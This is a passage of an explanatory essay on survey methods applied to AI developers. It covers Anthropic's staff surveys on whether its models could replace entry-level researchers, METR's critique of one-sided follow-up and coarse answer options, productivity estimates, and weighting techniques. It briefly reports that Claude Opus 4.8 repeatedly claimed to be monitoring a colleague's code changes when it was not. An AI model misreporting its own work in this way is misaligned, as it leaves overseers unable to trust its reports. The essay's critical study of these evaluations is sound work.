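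Companies that ignore or mislead the AI Office risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. The threat of fines should produce far more answers than a voluntary questionnaire, but the Commission hasn't named the recipients of its requests. Outsiders can't calculate a response rate or see what the companies wrote.

Requiring developers to answer can also increase the skew towards large ones. Suppose five of ten large developers and five of ten small ones answer a voluntary survey, and a law then makes all ten large ones answer. The overall response rate rises from 50% to 75%, but large developers' share of the answers rises from half to two-thirds. If large developers have better practices than small ones, the survey average moves further from the true average.

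Supervision by regulators has a similar effect. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) describes how Britain's data protection regulator chose 11 of the largest model developers operating in the country and reported in October 2026 that ten had made or promised changes. The regulator paused the participation of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into its Grok system. The published group therefore leaves out smaller developers and the company under the most serious scrutiny.

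A regulator can reduce the skew by using its powers on companies that have stayed silent. The EU did this when it sent copyright requests to companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. A surveyor without legal powers can use the large developers' compulsory disclosures and spend its recruitment budget on companies below the legal thresholds. Asking these companies the questions that large developers must answer by law would make the two sets of answers comparable.

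## Wording, pressure and self-assessment in staff surveys

A survey can give misleading results even when everyone answers it. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace a junior colleague, and it reported results for all 16. The share who thought so fell from 31% to zero after Anthropic questioned some of them again.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

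Anthropic's safety policy at the time included a threshold for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to describe the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because it had passed most of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the decision on whether it had crossed the threshold rested mainly on the staff survey.

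The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", the company's entry-level grade, within three months if engineers improved its tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it instructions and access to other programs. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible.

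Anthropic then contacted those last five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their view; some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that all five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. The summary of METR's original review (2026) described Anthropic's counting of a missing answer as a "no" as a significant issue. METR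 dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

### Following up only one side

Anthropic had a good reason to follow up with people whose answers seemed inconsistent. But some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may also have misread the question, and nobody checked their answers in the same way. Correcting mistakes in only one direction shifts a survey's result in that direction.

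In an invented example, 30 of 100 employees would answer yes to a survey question if they understood it, and the other 70 would answer no. One in five people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, so 6 of the 30 say no and 14 of the 70 say yes.

| Invented case | Number saying yes |
|---|---|
| First answers | 38 |
| After following up only those who said yes | 24 |
| After following up everyone | 30 |

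Following up only on the yeses removes the 14 mistaken yeses but leaves the six mistaken noes, so the result goes from eight points too high to six points too low. A surveyor who can't follow up with everyone could contact a random sample of those who answered yes and another of those who answered no. In Anthropic's case, a matching check would have included anyone who answered "unlikely" but reported an enormous productivity gain from the model.

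METR suggests that employees may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed these five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of their replies. Anthropic could write to them because it knew who had given each answer. An anonymous survey would have prevented this contact, but also any clarification. Sending everyone a reworded question would avoid the problem.

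Anthropic published the first answers alongside the final ones, which is how outsiders know that almost a third of the group initially gave the opposite answer.

### Options, framing and sample size

METR's more serious objection was that the answer options were too coarse. Someone who thought replacement almost impossible and someone who gave it a 45% chance would both have chosen "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. But Anthropic was using the survey to support a claim that the risk of catastrophe was "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage.

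The form's wording may also have influenced people's answers. Its title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and its opening line said the survey was one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. An employee could easily infer which answer the company expected. METR thought it reasonable to tell staff the survey's purpose, but recommended more neutral wording. It rated both the framing and the selective follow-up as minor issues.

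METR also rated the sample size as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a simple random sample, a result of 0 out of 16 would still be compatible with about 17% of staff holding the opposite view. The first result, 5 out of 16, would be compatible with about 11% to 59%. But Anthropic chose the sample deliberately. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, so this one included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic acknowledged that heavy users know a model best, but that their work may be unusually easy to automate. METR asked Anthropic to use a larger sample next time and to describe how much access participants had to the model, and for how long.

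A larger sample wouldn't correct mistakes the staff shared. METR also doubted that people who had barely used a model could judge how much engineers might improve it.

METR also thought the question missed part of the risk, because AI could greatly speed up AI research without completely replacing any researcher. For example, AI could write all the code and run all the experiments while people chose the direction. Employees could then correctly answer "no" to the question about replacement even though the danger remained.

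Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR was not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But Anthropic made no redactions, and the bluntness of the published criticism suggests that the veto did little to soften it.

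### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next, much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), one person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up this time, but said it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

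| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement | 2 | 1 |
| Could become one in three months | 3 | 4 |
| Total, first answers | 31% | 28% |
| Total, after follow-up | 0%, with one person not answering directly | No follow-up |

The headline results rise from 0% to 28% only because the first figure is from answers given after a follow-up and the second is from answers given before one. The initial answers fell from 31% to 28%, and the samples are too small for a three-point difference to mean anything.

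Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) adds that the Mythos Preview survey broke the job down into specific abilities, such as managing a day's or a week's work alone, checking results and obeying safety instructions. About 13 of the 18 participants thought the model could already manage a day's work alone, while only about two thought it understood the organisation's priorities as well as an L4. These questions are easier to interpret than one about replacing a person, and they show where the model falls short. However, the lowest option still covered every probability below 50%. Anthropic also warned that the participants had no training in forecasting and that it had asked them to spend only ten minutes on the survey.

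METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on 25 March, 13 days before the Mythos Preview card came out, so the survey may already have been finished.

By then, the survey mattered less to Anthropic's decision. A new version of its policy had replaced the old threshold with a higher one, which a model would cross by substituting for the company's whole research staff or by roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on its experience of using the model every day. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgment, drawing on conversations with employees and observations of their work. This approach uses far more information than a ten-minute form, but outsiders can't inspect it, and the officer may hear more from some employees than from others.

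Anthropic ran no separate survey for Opus 4.7 because the model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, says the company did not survey staff about that model either. The card describes five failures that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly said it was monitoring a colleague's code changes when it wasn't. Such examples are harder to misunderstand than an opinion about whether a model could replace an L4, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development, and said METR's testing supported this.

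### The fourfold productivity figure

The Opus 4.6 survey also asked how much more productive the model made people. Answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output, and a mean of 152%. In a group this small, one extreme answer can change the mean a lot. If all 16 people answered and only one said 700%, removing that answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported an average gain in staff output of about four times. Many readers took this to mean that the company was now working strikingly fast. The Opus 4.7 card later explained that the figure came from an informal Slack poll. The poll asked staff to compare their output over the past week with what they would have produced without AI, and 130 people chose from eight options ranging from 1× to 20× or more.

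The average was a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n answers), so very high answers raise it less than they would raise an ordinary mean. For answers of 2×, 3× and 10×, the ordinary mean is 5× and the geometric mean is about 3.9×.

Participation was voluntary, and employees were told to skip the poll if they had not made meaningful use of the model, so it would have missed those who tried the model briefly and gave up. The lowest option was "no gain", so employees whom the model had slowed down could not report it. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain about the number and that quick reactions to such a question were unlikely to be reliable. It found the poll more useful for tracking changes over time.

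The gain appears to have grown from about 2.5× with Opus 4.6 to 4× with Mythos Preview, but part of the increase could come from a change in method. The first figure is an ordinary mean from 16 people chosen to include lighter users, while the second is a geometric mean from 130 volunteers.

The meaning of the fourfold gain is also disputed. Anthropic said the gain did not make AI progress four times faster, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that the gain sped up overall progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× in this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed.

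*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had not made clear what it was claiming. One natural reading is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, working without AI, could fit four hours of work into each hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely and guessed that the real figure, defined this way, was about 1.55×. If it were 4×, Redwood would expect AI to automate coding in a little over one year instead of four. Redwood also disputed Anthropic's second estimate. It guessed that the pace of progress would double if staff worked about five times faster at everything, whereas Anthropic's numbers imply that doubling it would take a gain of around 40×.

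The two estimates conflict less than they seem to if the Slack poll measured something weaker than Redwood's definition, which Redwood said was possible. Respondents may think first of the tasks that AI has transformed and overlook the rest. As a made-up example, suppose that coding takes up half of an engineer's week, and that AI makes it ten times faster but doesn't shorten meetings or waiting for experiments. The same work then takes 55% as long, a 1.8× speedup. An engineer thinking mainly about the coding might well choose 5× or 10×.

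Redwood welcomed the extra detail in the Opus 4.7 card. Publishing the question let outsiders see that the 4× figure was a rough average of quick impressions. Anthropic could have made this clear when it first gave the figure.

### Speed and value

AI can also change which tasks people choose to do. A researcher who would never have spent a month building a small website may build one if AI reduces the work to an afternoon. In a similar example from METR, someone spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work and four hours on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The same work would take 36 + (4 × 30) = 156 hours without AI, so the person can truthfully report a 3.9× speed-up.

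But without AI, this person would have spent the four hours on ordinary work rather than 120 hours on the website. If the website is worth six hours of ordinary work (an invented value), they produced the equivalent of 42 hours' work in a 40-hour week, a gain of only 5%.

To separate gains in speed from gains in value, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers, between February and April 2026 about how AI had changed both. The median reported gain in speed was 3×. METR asked about value in three ways, including how long it would take to produce equally valuable work without AI and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, would be needed to replace them. The three medians for value ranged from 1.4× to 2×.

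A question about speed can give a figure twice as large as a question about value, even when the same people answer both. Value is more relevant to judging whether AI is accelerating research, but it is harder to estimate. Two of METR's three questions about value should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not.

METR's sample was also far from representative. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, compared with a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. METR leaned weakly towards the explanation that its employees knew about its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and had adjusted their answers to be more accurate. The employees could equally have adjusted too far, or they could do work that AI helps less.

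METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10× on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It removed ten of the original 359 respondents after checking for inconsistent answers.

METR recommends that future surveys inside AI companies ask about value, use a big enough sample, and ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains instead of relying on employees to judge themselves. A manager can see a whole team's work, but managers at a company that sells AI also have reasons to believe that AI works well.

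### How far perceived speed can be from measured speed

METR tested people's self-assessment more directly in a randomized trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%.

The finding of a slowdown is now out of date, since the models of early 2025 were far weaker than those of 2026. The trial is still useful evidence that skilled people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, even when they have just finished it, because they can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

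There is more than one way to correct Anthropic's fourfold figure using this result. A fourfold speed-up means that a 100-minute task seems to take 25 minutes. If staff underestimate the time for that task by 40 minutes, it really takes 65 minutes, and the true gain is about 1.5×. If they err in the same proportion as the developers, who felt they had spent 80 minutes for every 119 they spent, the task takes about 37 minutes and the gain is 2.7×. The trial doesn't show which correction is right, or whether staff at Anthropic in 2026 made the same kind of mistake.

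METR notes that surveys have generally found larger productivity gains than experiments. But most experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys came later, so better tools may explain part of the gap. A company could run its own trial by randomly withholding AI from some tasks. That becomes more expensive as models improve, because withholding AI then adds more time to each task.

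### Indirect questions about sensitive subjects

Better wording helps employees who misunderstand a question, but it does little for those who fear retaliation and may answer falsely even on a form that promises anonymity. List experiments and randomized response let a surveyor estimate how common something is without learning any one person's answer.

In a list experiment, the surveyor randomly divides people into two groups and asks each person only how many statements on a list are true for them. The control group's list has a few harmless statements, such as "I worked from home yesterday". The treatment group's list adds a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared for my job." Because the groups are random, both should have about the same average for the harmless statements, so any difference between their overall averages estimates the share of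 people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

In this example with invented numbers, the control group averages 1.9 true statements and the treatment group averages 2.2. The difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% of staff have kept quiet.

The weakness of the method is its precision, because the answers to the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With 150 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is

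√(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.115, or about 11.5 percentage points.

If the surveyor had asked all 300 directly and they had answered honestly, it would have been

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 300) = 0.026, or about 2.6 points.

The list experiment's 95% range therefore runs from about 7% to 53%, compared with 25% to 35% for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 19 times as many people, or 5,700, which is more than Anthropic's staff in September 2026. With 300 people, the list experiment is the better choice if fear would bias the direct result by more than about 11 points. Below that, the direct question's bias adds less error than the list experiment's extra noise.

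Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully. If all of them are true of someone in the treatment group, admitting to the sensitive one means giving the highest possible number, which reveals that person's answer. Including two statements that are rarely true of the same person makes this less likely and reduces random variation. People may still give a lower number because the sensitive statement alarmed them.

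The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965. In one common version, each person rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else tells the truth. The surveyor never sees the die, so a "yes" may only reflect the roll.

If 110 of 300 people say yes, the surveyor can estimate that about 50 did so because they rolled a one. The other 60 came from the 200 or so who rolled between two and five, which again gives 30%. The standard error is about 4.2 points, much lower than the list experiment's 11.5.

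The protection is only partial, however. In this example, about 68% of the people who say yes have in fact kept quiet, compared with 8% of those who say no. A worried employee may sense this and refuse to say yes even after rolling a one. If a fifth of staff always said no, regardless of the roll or the truth, the estimate would fall from 30% to 19%. In an online survey, staff may also suspect that the software records the rolls of an electronic die, so rolling a real one at home would be safer.

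There is some evidence that list experiments and randomized response reduce false answers. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion, then compared the results with the official count. Direct questions clearly underestimated the vote against the measure, while both methods came closer. Employees may be harder than those voters to convince that the methods protect them, because the questions are about their employer, who may also read the results.

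Neither method would have helped much with Anthropic's survey of 16 people. With eight people in each group and the same standard deviation, a list experiment would have had a standard error of 50 percentage points. Both methods are also meant for people who know the truth but are afraid to say it, whereas Anthropic's staff were trying to predict how much a model could improve in three months.

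## Reweighting the answers

Even after reminders, payments and careful wording, some groups of staff answer far more often than others. Weighting corrects for this by counting answers from underrepresented groups more heavily. It needs no new answers, but it can only correct differences that the surveyor knows about.

### Three companies and 300 answers

Suppose a survey asks all 12,000 employees of three developers whether they can raise concerns safely. (All the numbers are invented.)

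| Company | Staff | Answers | Said yes | Share saying yes | Staff per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 200 | 160 | 80% | 15 |
| B | 5,000 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 62.5 |
| C | 4,000 | 20 | 7 | 35% | 200 |
| All | 12,000 | 300 | 215 | 71.7% | 40 |

The raw result is 71.7%, but it overweights company A, which employs a quarter of the staff and supplied two-thirds of the answers. Company A's staff also feel safest.

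To weight the answers, the surveyor divides each company's headcount by its number of answers. Each answer from A then stands for 15 employees, and each answer from C for 200. The yes answers stand for 2,400 people at A (160 × 15), 3,000 at B and 1,400 at C. That makes 6,800 of the 12,000 staff, or 56.7%, which is 15 percentage points below the raw result.

The weighted result is less precise, because C's 20 answers now carry a third of the total weight. If one person at C had said no instead of yes, the result would have fallen by 1.7 points. The same change at A would have lowered it by about 0.1 points. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish proposed a way to measure this loss:

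effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 12,000, and their squares add up to 1,157,500 (200 × 15² + 80 × 62.5² + 20 × 200²). Dividing 12,000² by 1,157,500 gives about 124, so the 300 answers are about as precise as 124 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows from 5.6 points to 8.7. If the companies had supplied 75, 125 and 100 answers, in proportion to their size, every weight would have been 40 and the weighting would not have reduced precision.

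Kish's formula approximates only the effect of unequal weights. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that unequal weights can even be efficient, for example when answers vary much more in some industries than in others. In the invented survey, a calculation that uses each company's own spread of answers gives a margin of 8.4 points, so the approximation works well. Clustering usually reduces precision further, according to CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to survey software. Ten people on one team share a manager and may give similar answers, so they probably provide less information than ten people from ten teams.

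Surveyors sometimes cap the largest weights. Capping C's weight at 100 here would raise the effective sample size to 179, but it would also push the result back up to 61%, because C would count as half its real size.

The headcounts also have to be accurate. Published figures for OpenAI's staff range from about 4,500 to more than 10,000. If company C had 8,000 staff instead of 4,000, the weighted result would be 51%.

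The choice of groups can matter just as much. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that the rate of AI use for coding help among surveyed students at an elite college was 37.0% when weighted by field of study and 45.3% when weighted by gender and year group. This was the largest such change in the study, and it arose because gender was linked to the choice of coding-related subjects. Surveyors should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could easily pick the weighting that gives the answer they prefer.

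Weighting by a characteristic that has little to do with the answer does almost nothing to correct bias. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. For a question about raising concerns, a person's employer, role and seniority probably matter more than their age.

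### Weighting by several characteristics

Dividing staff by company, role and seniority can produce too many groups for the number of answers. Nine companies, four kinds of role and three levels of seniority make 108 groups, so 300 answers would average fewer than three per group. Three methods deal with this, and each needs different data.

| Method | Data needed | Available for frontier developers? |
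|---|---|---|
| Raking | A separate total for each characteristic | Company totals are, though some conflict; totals by role and seniority appear not to be public |
| Weighting by chance of answering | Facts about everyone invited, including people who don't answer | Only if the surveyor starts from a list of named people |
| Multilevel regression with poststratification | A headcount for every combination, such as senior engineers at company B | Apparently only inside the companies |

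In raking, the surveyor adjusts for one characteristic at a time and repeats the process until all the totals match. In another invented example, 40 junior researchers, 30 senior researchers, 20 junior engineers and 10 senior engineers answer a survey. Their company discloses that half its staff are researchers and that 60% are junior, but not how many are both. The surveyor first scales the 70 researchers down to 50 and the 30 engineers up to 50. Junior staff now make up 61.9% of the weighted sample, so the surveyor scales them down to 60% and senior staff up to 40%. This pushes researchers slightly off target, to 50.2%, and another round or two removes the remaining error.

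Raking preserves the relationship between role and seniority found in the sample. If senior engineers are unusually reluctant to answer, even compared with other engineers and other senior staff, the weighted totals for role and seniority can both match the population while senior engineers remain underrepresented.

According to *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), raking removes imbalances with a modest loss of precision when the totals are correct and the groups aren't too small. The totals must also describe the right population. That study surveyed Americans who use AI assistants, so its researchers estimated the age and education of AI users and raked to those figures instead of figures for all adults. Similarly, a survey of a developer's technical staff shouldn't use company totals that include the sales team.

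Surveyors can reweight answers using each person's estimated chance of answering. They use a regression to estimate this chance for everyone invited, then give each respondent a weight of one divided by it. A respondent with an estimated 10% chance of answering counts as ten people.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows how uneven such weights can become. Grace and colleagues found separate effects of employer, gender, citations and region on the chance of answering. If these effects multiplied, which is a rough assumption, a highly cited woman working in industry in Asia would be 23% as likely as average to answer, and her answer would get more than four times the average weight. When the estimated chance of answering is low, a small error in it also changes the weight a lot. Someone with an estimated 1% chance counts as 100 people, but would count as only 50 if the estimate were 2%.

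The polling company YouGov reduced this problem in a survey for *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It sorted people into ten bands by their estimated chance of inclusion and weighted them by band, which limits the effect of any one bad estimate. It then adjusted the weights to match the population's gender, age, race, education and 2016 presidential vote. YouGov could do this because a large government survey describes American adults in detail, but there seems to be no equivalent for the staff of AI companies.

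A surveyor who has enough information about everyone invited can reweight the answers without such a benchmark. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used data on the field, publication rate, citations, career length and earlier AI use of everyone contacted. It weighted respondents to match that group, capping the most extreme weights, and the main results hardly changed. This is good evidence that imbalances in those five characteristics did little to bias the results, but it can't rule out bias from other sources.

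This method is hard to use in an anonymous staff survey. To assign weights, the surveyor has to ask respondents about their characteristics, and at a small developer, a person's role, seniority and team may be enough to identify them.

Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) first uses a statistical model to predict the share of yeses in every combination of company, role and seniority. The model pulls the estimates for groups with few answers towards the average for similar groups. The surveyor then multiplies each prediction by the group's headcount and adds up the results.

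In the survey of companies A, B and C, suppose the model counts the average of the three companies, 58.3%, as five extra answers from each. The estimate for C rises from 35% to 39.7%:

(20 × 35 + 5 × 58.3) ÷ 25 = 39.7

A has 200 answers, so its estimate falls only from 80% to 79.5%. Weighting the new estimates by headcount gives 58.0% overall, up from 56.7%.

The adjustment makes C's figure depend less on which 20 people happened to respond. But if C really is much worse than the others, the adjustment hides part of the problem. The model also has to estimate how much companies differ, and three companies, or even nine, provide little information about that. MRP can produce a figure even for a group with no answers, but that figure comes entirely from the model.

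### Worried staff

All these methods assume that, within each group, people who answer resemble people who don't. For company C, this means treating 20 people as representative of 4,000.

There are good reasons to doubt this assumption. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey says that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and that a handful wrote in to check that colleagues had been invited. It also says that a few people declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such refusals might account for about 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. At a frontier developer, worried staff may be either more eager or more afraid than their colleagues to answer a survey about safety.

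Suppose that in each of the three invented companies, staff who feel unsafe are twice as likely to answer as staff who feel safe. Each "no" from company A then represents half as many people as each "yes", so its 40 "no" answers count as 20. The true share of A's staff who feel safe is 160 out of 180, or 89%. If staff who feel unsafe are instead half as likely to answer, the 40 "no" answers count as 80, and the true share is 67%.

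| How often unsafe staff answer, compared with safe staff | A | B | C | True share who feel safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as often | 89% | 75% | 52% | 71% |
| Equally often | 80% | 60% | 35% | 57% |
| Half as often | 67% | 43% | 21% | 42% |

The survey collects the same 300 forms in all three cases, and weighting by company gives 56.7% every time. The surveyor can't tell from the forms which case is true.

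In the top row, weighting makes the result less accurate. The raw figure of 71.7% is less than a point from the truth because two biases happen to cancel out. Too many answers come from A, where staff feel safe, and too many come from worried people within each company. Weighting removes only the first bias and leaves the result 14 points too low.

Adding role and seniority to the weights would help if worried staff were mostly in particular jobs. It wouldn't correct for differences in fear between engineers with the same job and grade, because headcount data don't include how afraid people are.

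### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in an unweighted average:

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *s*

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, *s* is the standard deviation of the answers the whole population would give, and *r* is the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer. This correlation is zero if people who would say yes and people who would say no are equally likely to respond.

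In the invented survey, 300 of 12,000 staff answered, so *f* is 0.025 and the square root is about 6.24. If the true share of yeses is 56.7%, *s* is about 0.495. A correlation of 0.05 then gives

0.05 × 6.24 × 0.495 = 0.154, or about 15 points.

A correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would call tiny, gives the 300 raw answers the same typical error as a simple random sample of about 10 people. Kish's figure of 124 is much higher because it reflects only the precision lost to unequal weights, on the assumption that weighting has removed the bias.

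The correlation is easier to judge as a difference in response rates. If 56.7% of staff actually feel safe, that is 6,800 people, of whom 215 (3.2%) answered. Of the 5,200 who feel unsafe, 85 (1.6%) answered. The correlation between answering and feeling safe is then 0.048, so in this survey a correlation of about 0.05 means that staff who feel safe answer about twice as often as those who don't.

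A higher response rate makes the same correlation much less harmful:

| Share answering | Answers | Error with a correlation of 0.05 | Worth this many random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 300 | 15 points | 10 |
| 25% | 3,000 | 4.3 points | 130 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 2.5 points | 390 |
| 80% | 9,600 | 1.2 points | 1,400 |

The post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that a sample of 99% of a population would have almost no error even if it were somewhat biased, but bias can still cause substantial error in a large sample that falls well short of that share. A developer's own staff survey with 80% participation could therefore be far more accurate than an outsider's survey with 300 volunteers. This advantage could disappear if employees were less honest with their employer than with an outsider, since Meng's formula assumes every answer is true.

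If the correlation and the share answering stay the same, a larger population leaves the error in percentage points unchanged but makes it larger relative to the margin of error. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump in 2016 and saying so in a large election survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible American voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 random ones. Among 12,000 employees, a correlation of 0.005 would be smaller than chance typically produces in a random sample.

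Meng extends the formula to weighted averages. Unequal weights multiply the error from any remaining correlation, by about 1.56 in the invented survey. Weighting by company therefore reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than 36%, from 0.05 to below 0.032. If it cuts the correlation to 0.01, the error falls to about 5 points.

A surveyor can't calculate the correlation from the survey itself, because everyone in the sample answered. Meng could estimate it for the 2016 election because the votes were later counted, and he suggests using estimates from similar surveys to judge how large the error might be. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough calculation because it also grades companies that don't answer its questionnaire. The correlation between answering and the overall score was negative in 2024 but about 0.78 in Summer 2026, so even an estimate from the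 same survey can have the wrong sign two years later.

Even when the truth is known, the correlation can be misread. *Big data, big problems* agrees with the researchers it criticises that an increase in the correlation doesn't necessarily mean a sample has become more skewed.

### Surveys of AI researchers

No large survey of AI researchers appears to have published weighted headline results. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Pew Research Center didn't weight its survey of 1,013 American AI experts because no definitive source describes the population they came from. Pew did weight the same report's survey of 5,410 ordinary Americans.

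The missing benchmarks could matter because Pew's experts differed by gender, which weighting would normally adjust for. Pew found that 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about a quarter of respondents were women. The organisers of the workplace survey that reached Google DeepMind put women's share of the field at about 22%, and women were only about 10% of the researchers in AI Impacts' samples. Weighting to the first figure would raise Pew's result to 57%, and weighting to the second would raise it to 60%. Neither benchmark describes American AI experts specifically, so Pew had good reason not to use either.

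Views also differed by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. A sample with too many academics would therefore make AI researchers look more distrustful than they are. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a report on a survey of AI researchers' migration plans, describes this skew as common in surveys of AI talent.

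The survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) may have the same skew, since about 77% of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations. If a sample with that mix had answered Pew's question about confidence as Pew's experts did, about 55% would have expressed little or no confidence. Weighting that sample to an equal split between universities and companies (an invented benchmark) would lower the figure to just under 50%.

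O'Donovan and colleagues describe no weighting in their methods. They say no ready-made list of AI researchers existed, so they built one from researchers with papers on a preprint server and invited 99,516 people from it at random. The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey, but 4.3% counting only the 4,260 people in the final analysis. The team could have estimated weights by looking up the employers and countries of a random sample of people who didn't respond. This might have been especially useful because the survey was only in English and just 8% of respondents who named a country worked in China.

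*Forecasting AI Progress* describes a regression for an earlier survey that uses public information about respondents and 446 nonrespondents to predict who answered. Researchers used it to test whether the two groups differed, but the same kind of model can also produce weights.

AI Impacts also has the data to weight its 2023 survey, although the methods section describes no weights. Weighting would probably barely change its best-known result, the median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, because respondents in industry and universities gave the same median. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, so giving the Asian group more weight would, if anything, raise the estimate. AI Impacts points out that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject.

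In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six, which could have changed the results. But in the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two venues held very similar opinions to the full sample.

None of this weighting would make the survey representative of frontier developers. Multiplying industry respondents' weights by about 1.6 would make up for their low response rate. But it would raise the weight of every industry respondent equally, including researchers at banks and chipmakers, so it wouldn't correct any shortage of frontier developers' staff within that group.

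## Setting limits when whole groups are missing

A weight multiplies answers that the surveyor already has, so it can't correct for a group that gave none. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 round, Mistral was the only European company and it didn't reply, so the weight for European companies would be one divided by zero, which is undefined.

The surveyor could merge Mistral with another region, but this adds no information about Mistral, and the result depends on the region chosen. Suppose the four American-owned respondents have a practice and Z.ai, the only Chinese respondent, lacks it. If the American answers stand for Mistral as well as xAI, the weighted share is six out of nine, or 67%. If Z.ai's answer stands for Mistral as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the share is five out of nine, or 56%.

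Groups with no respondents are normal in a survey of nine companies. Sorting the companies by region and size already leaves several groups with a single member, and if that company doesn't respond, its group is empty. In a survey of thousands of employees, by contrast, an empty group is usually small and can be merged with a similar one.

### Worst-case bounds

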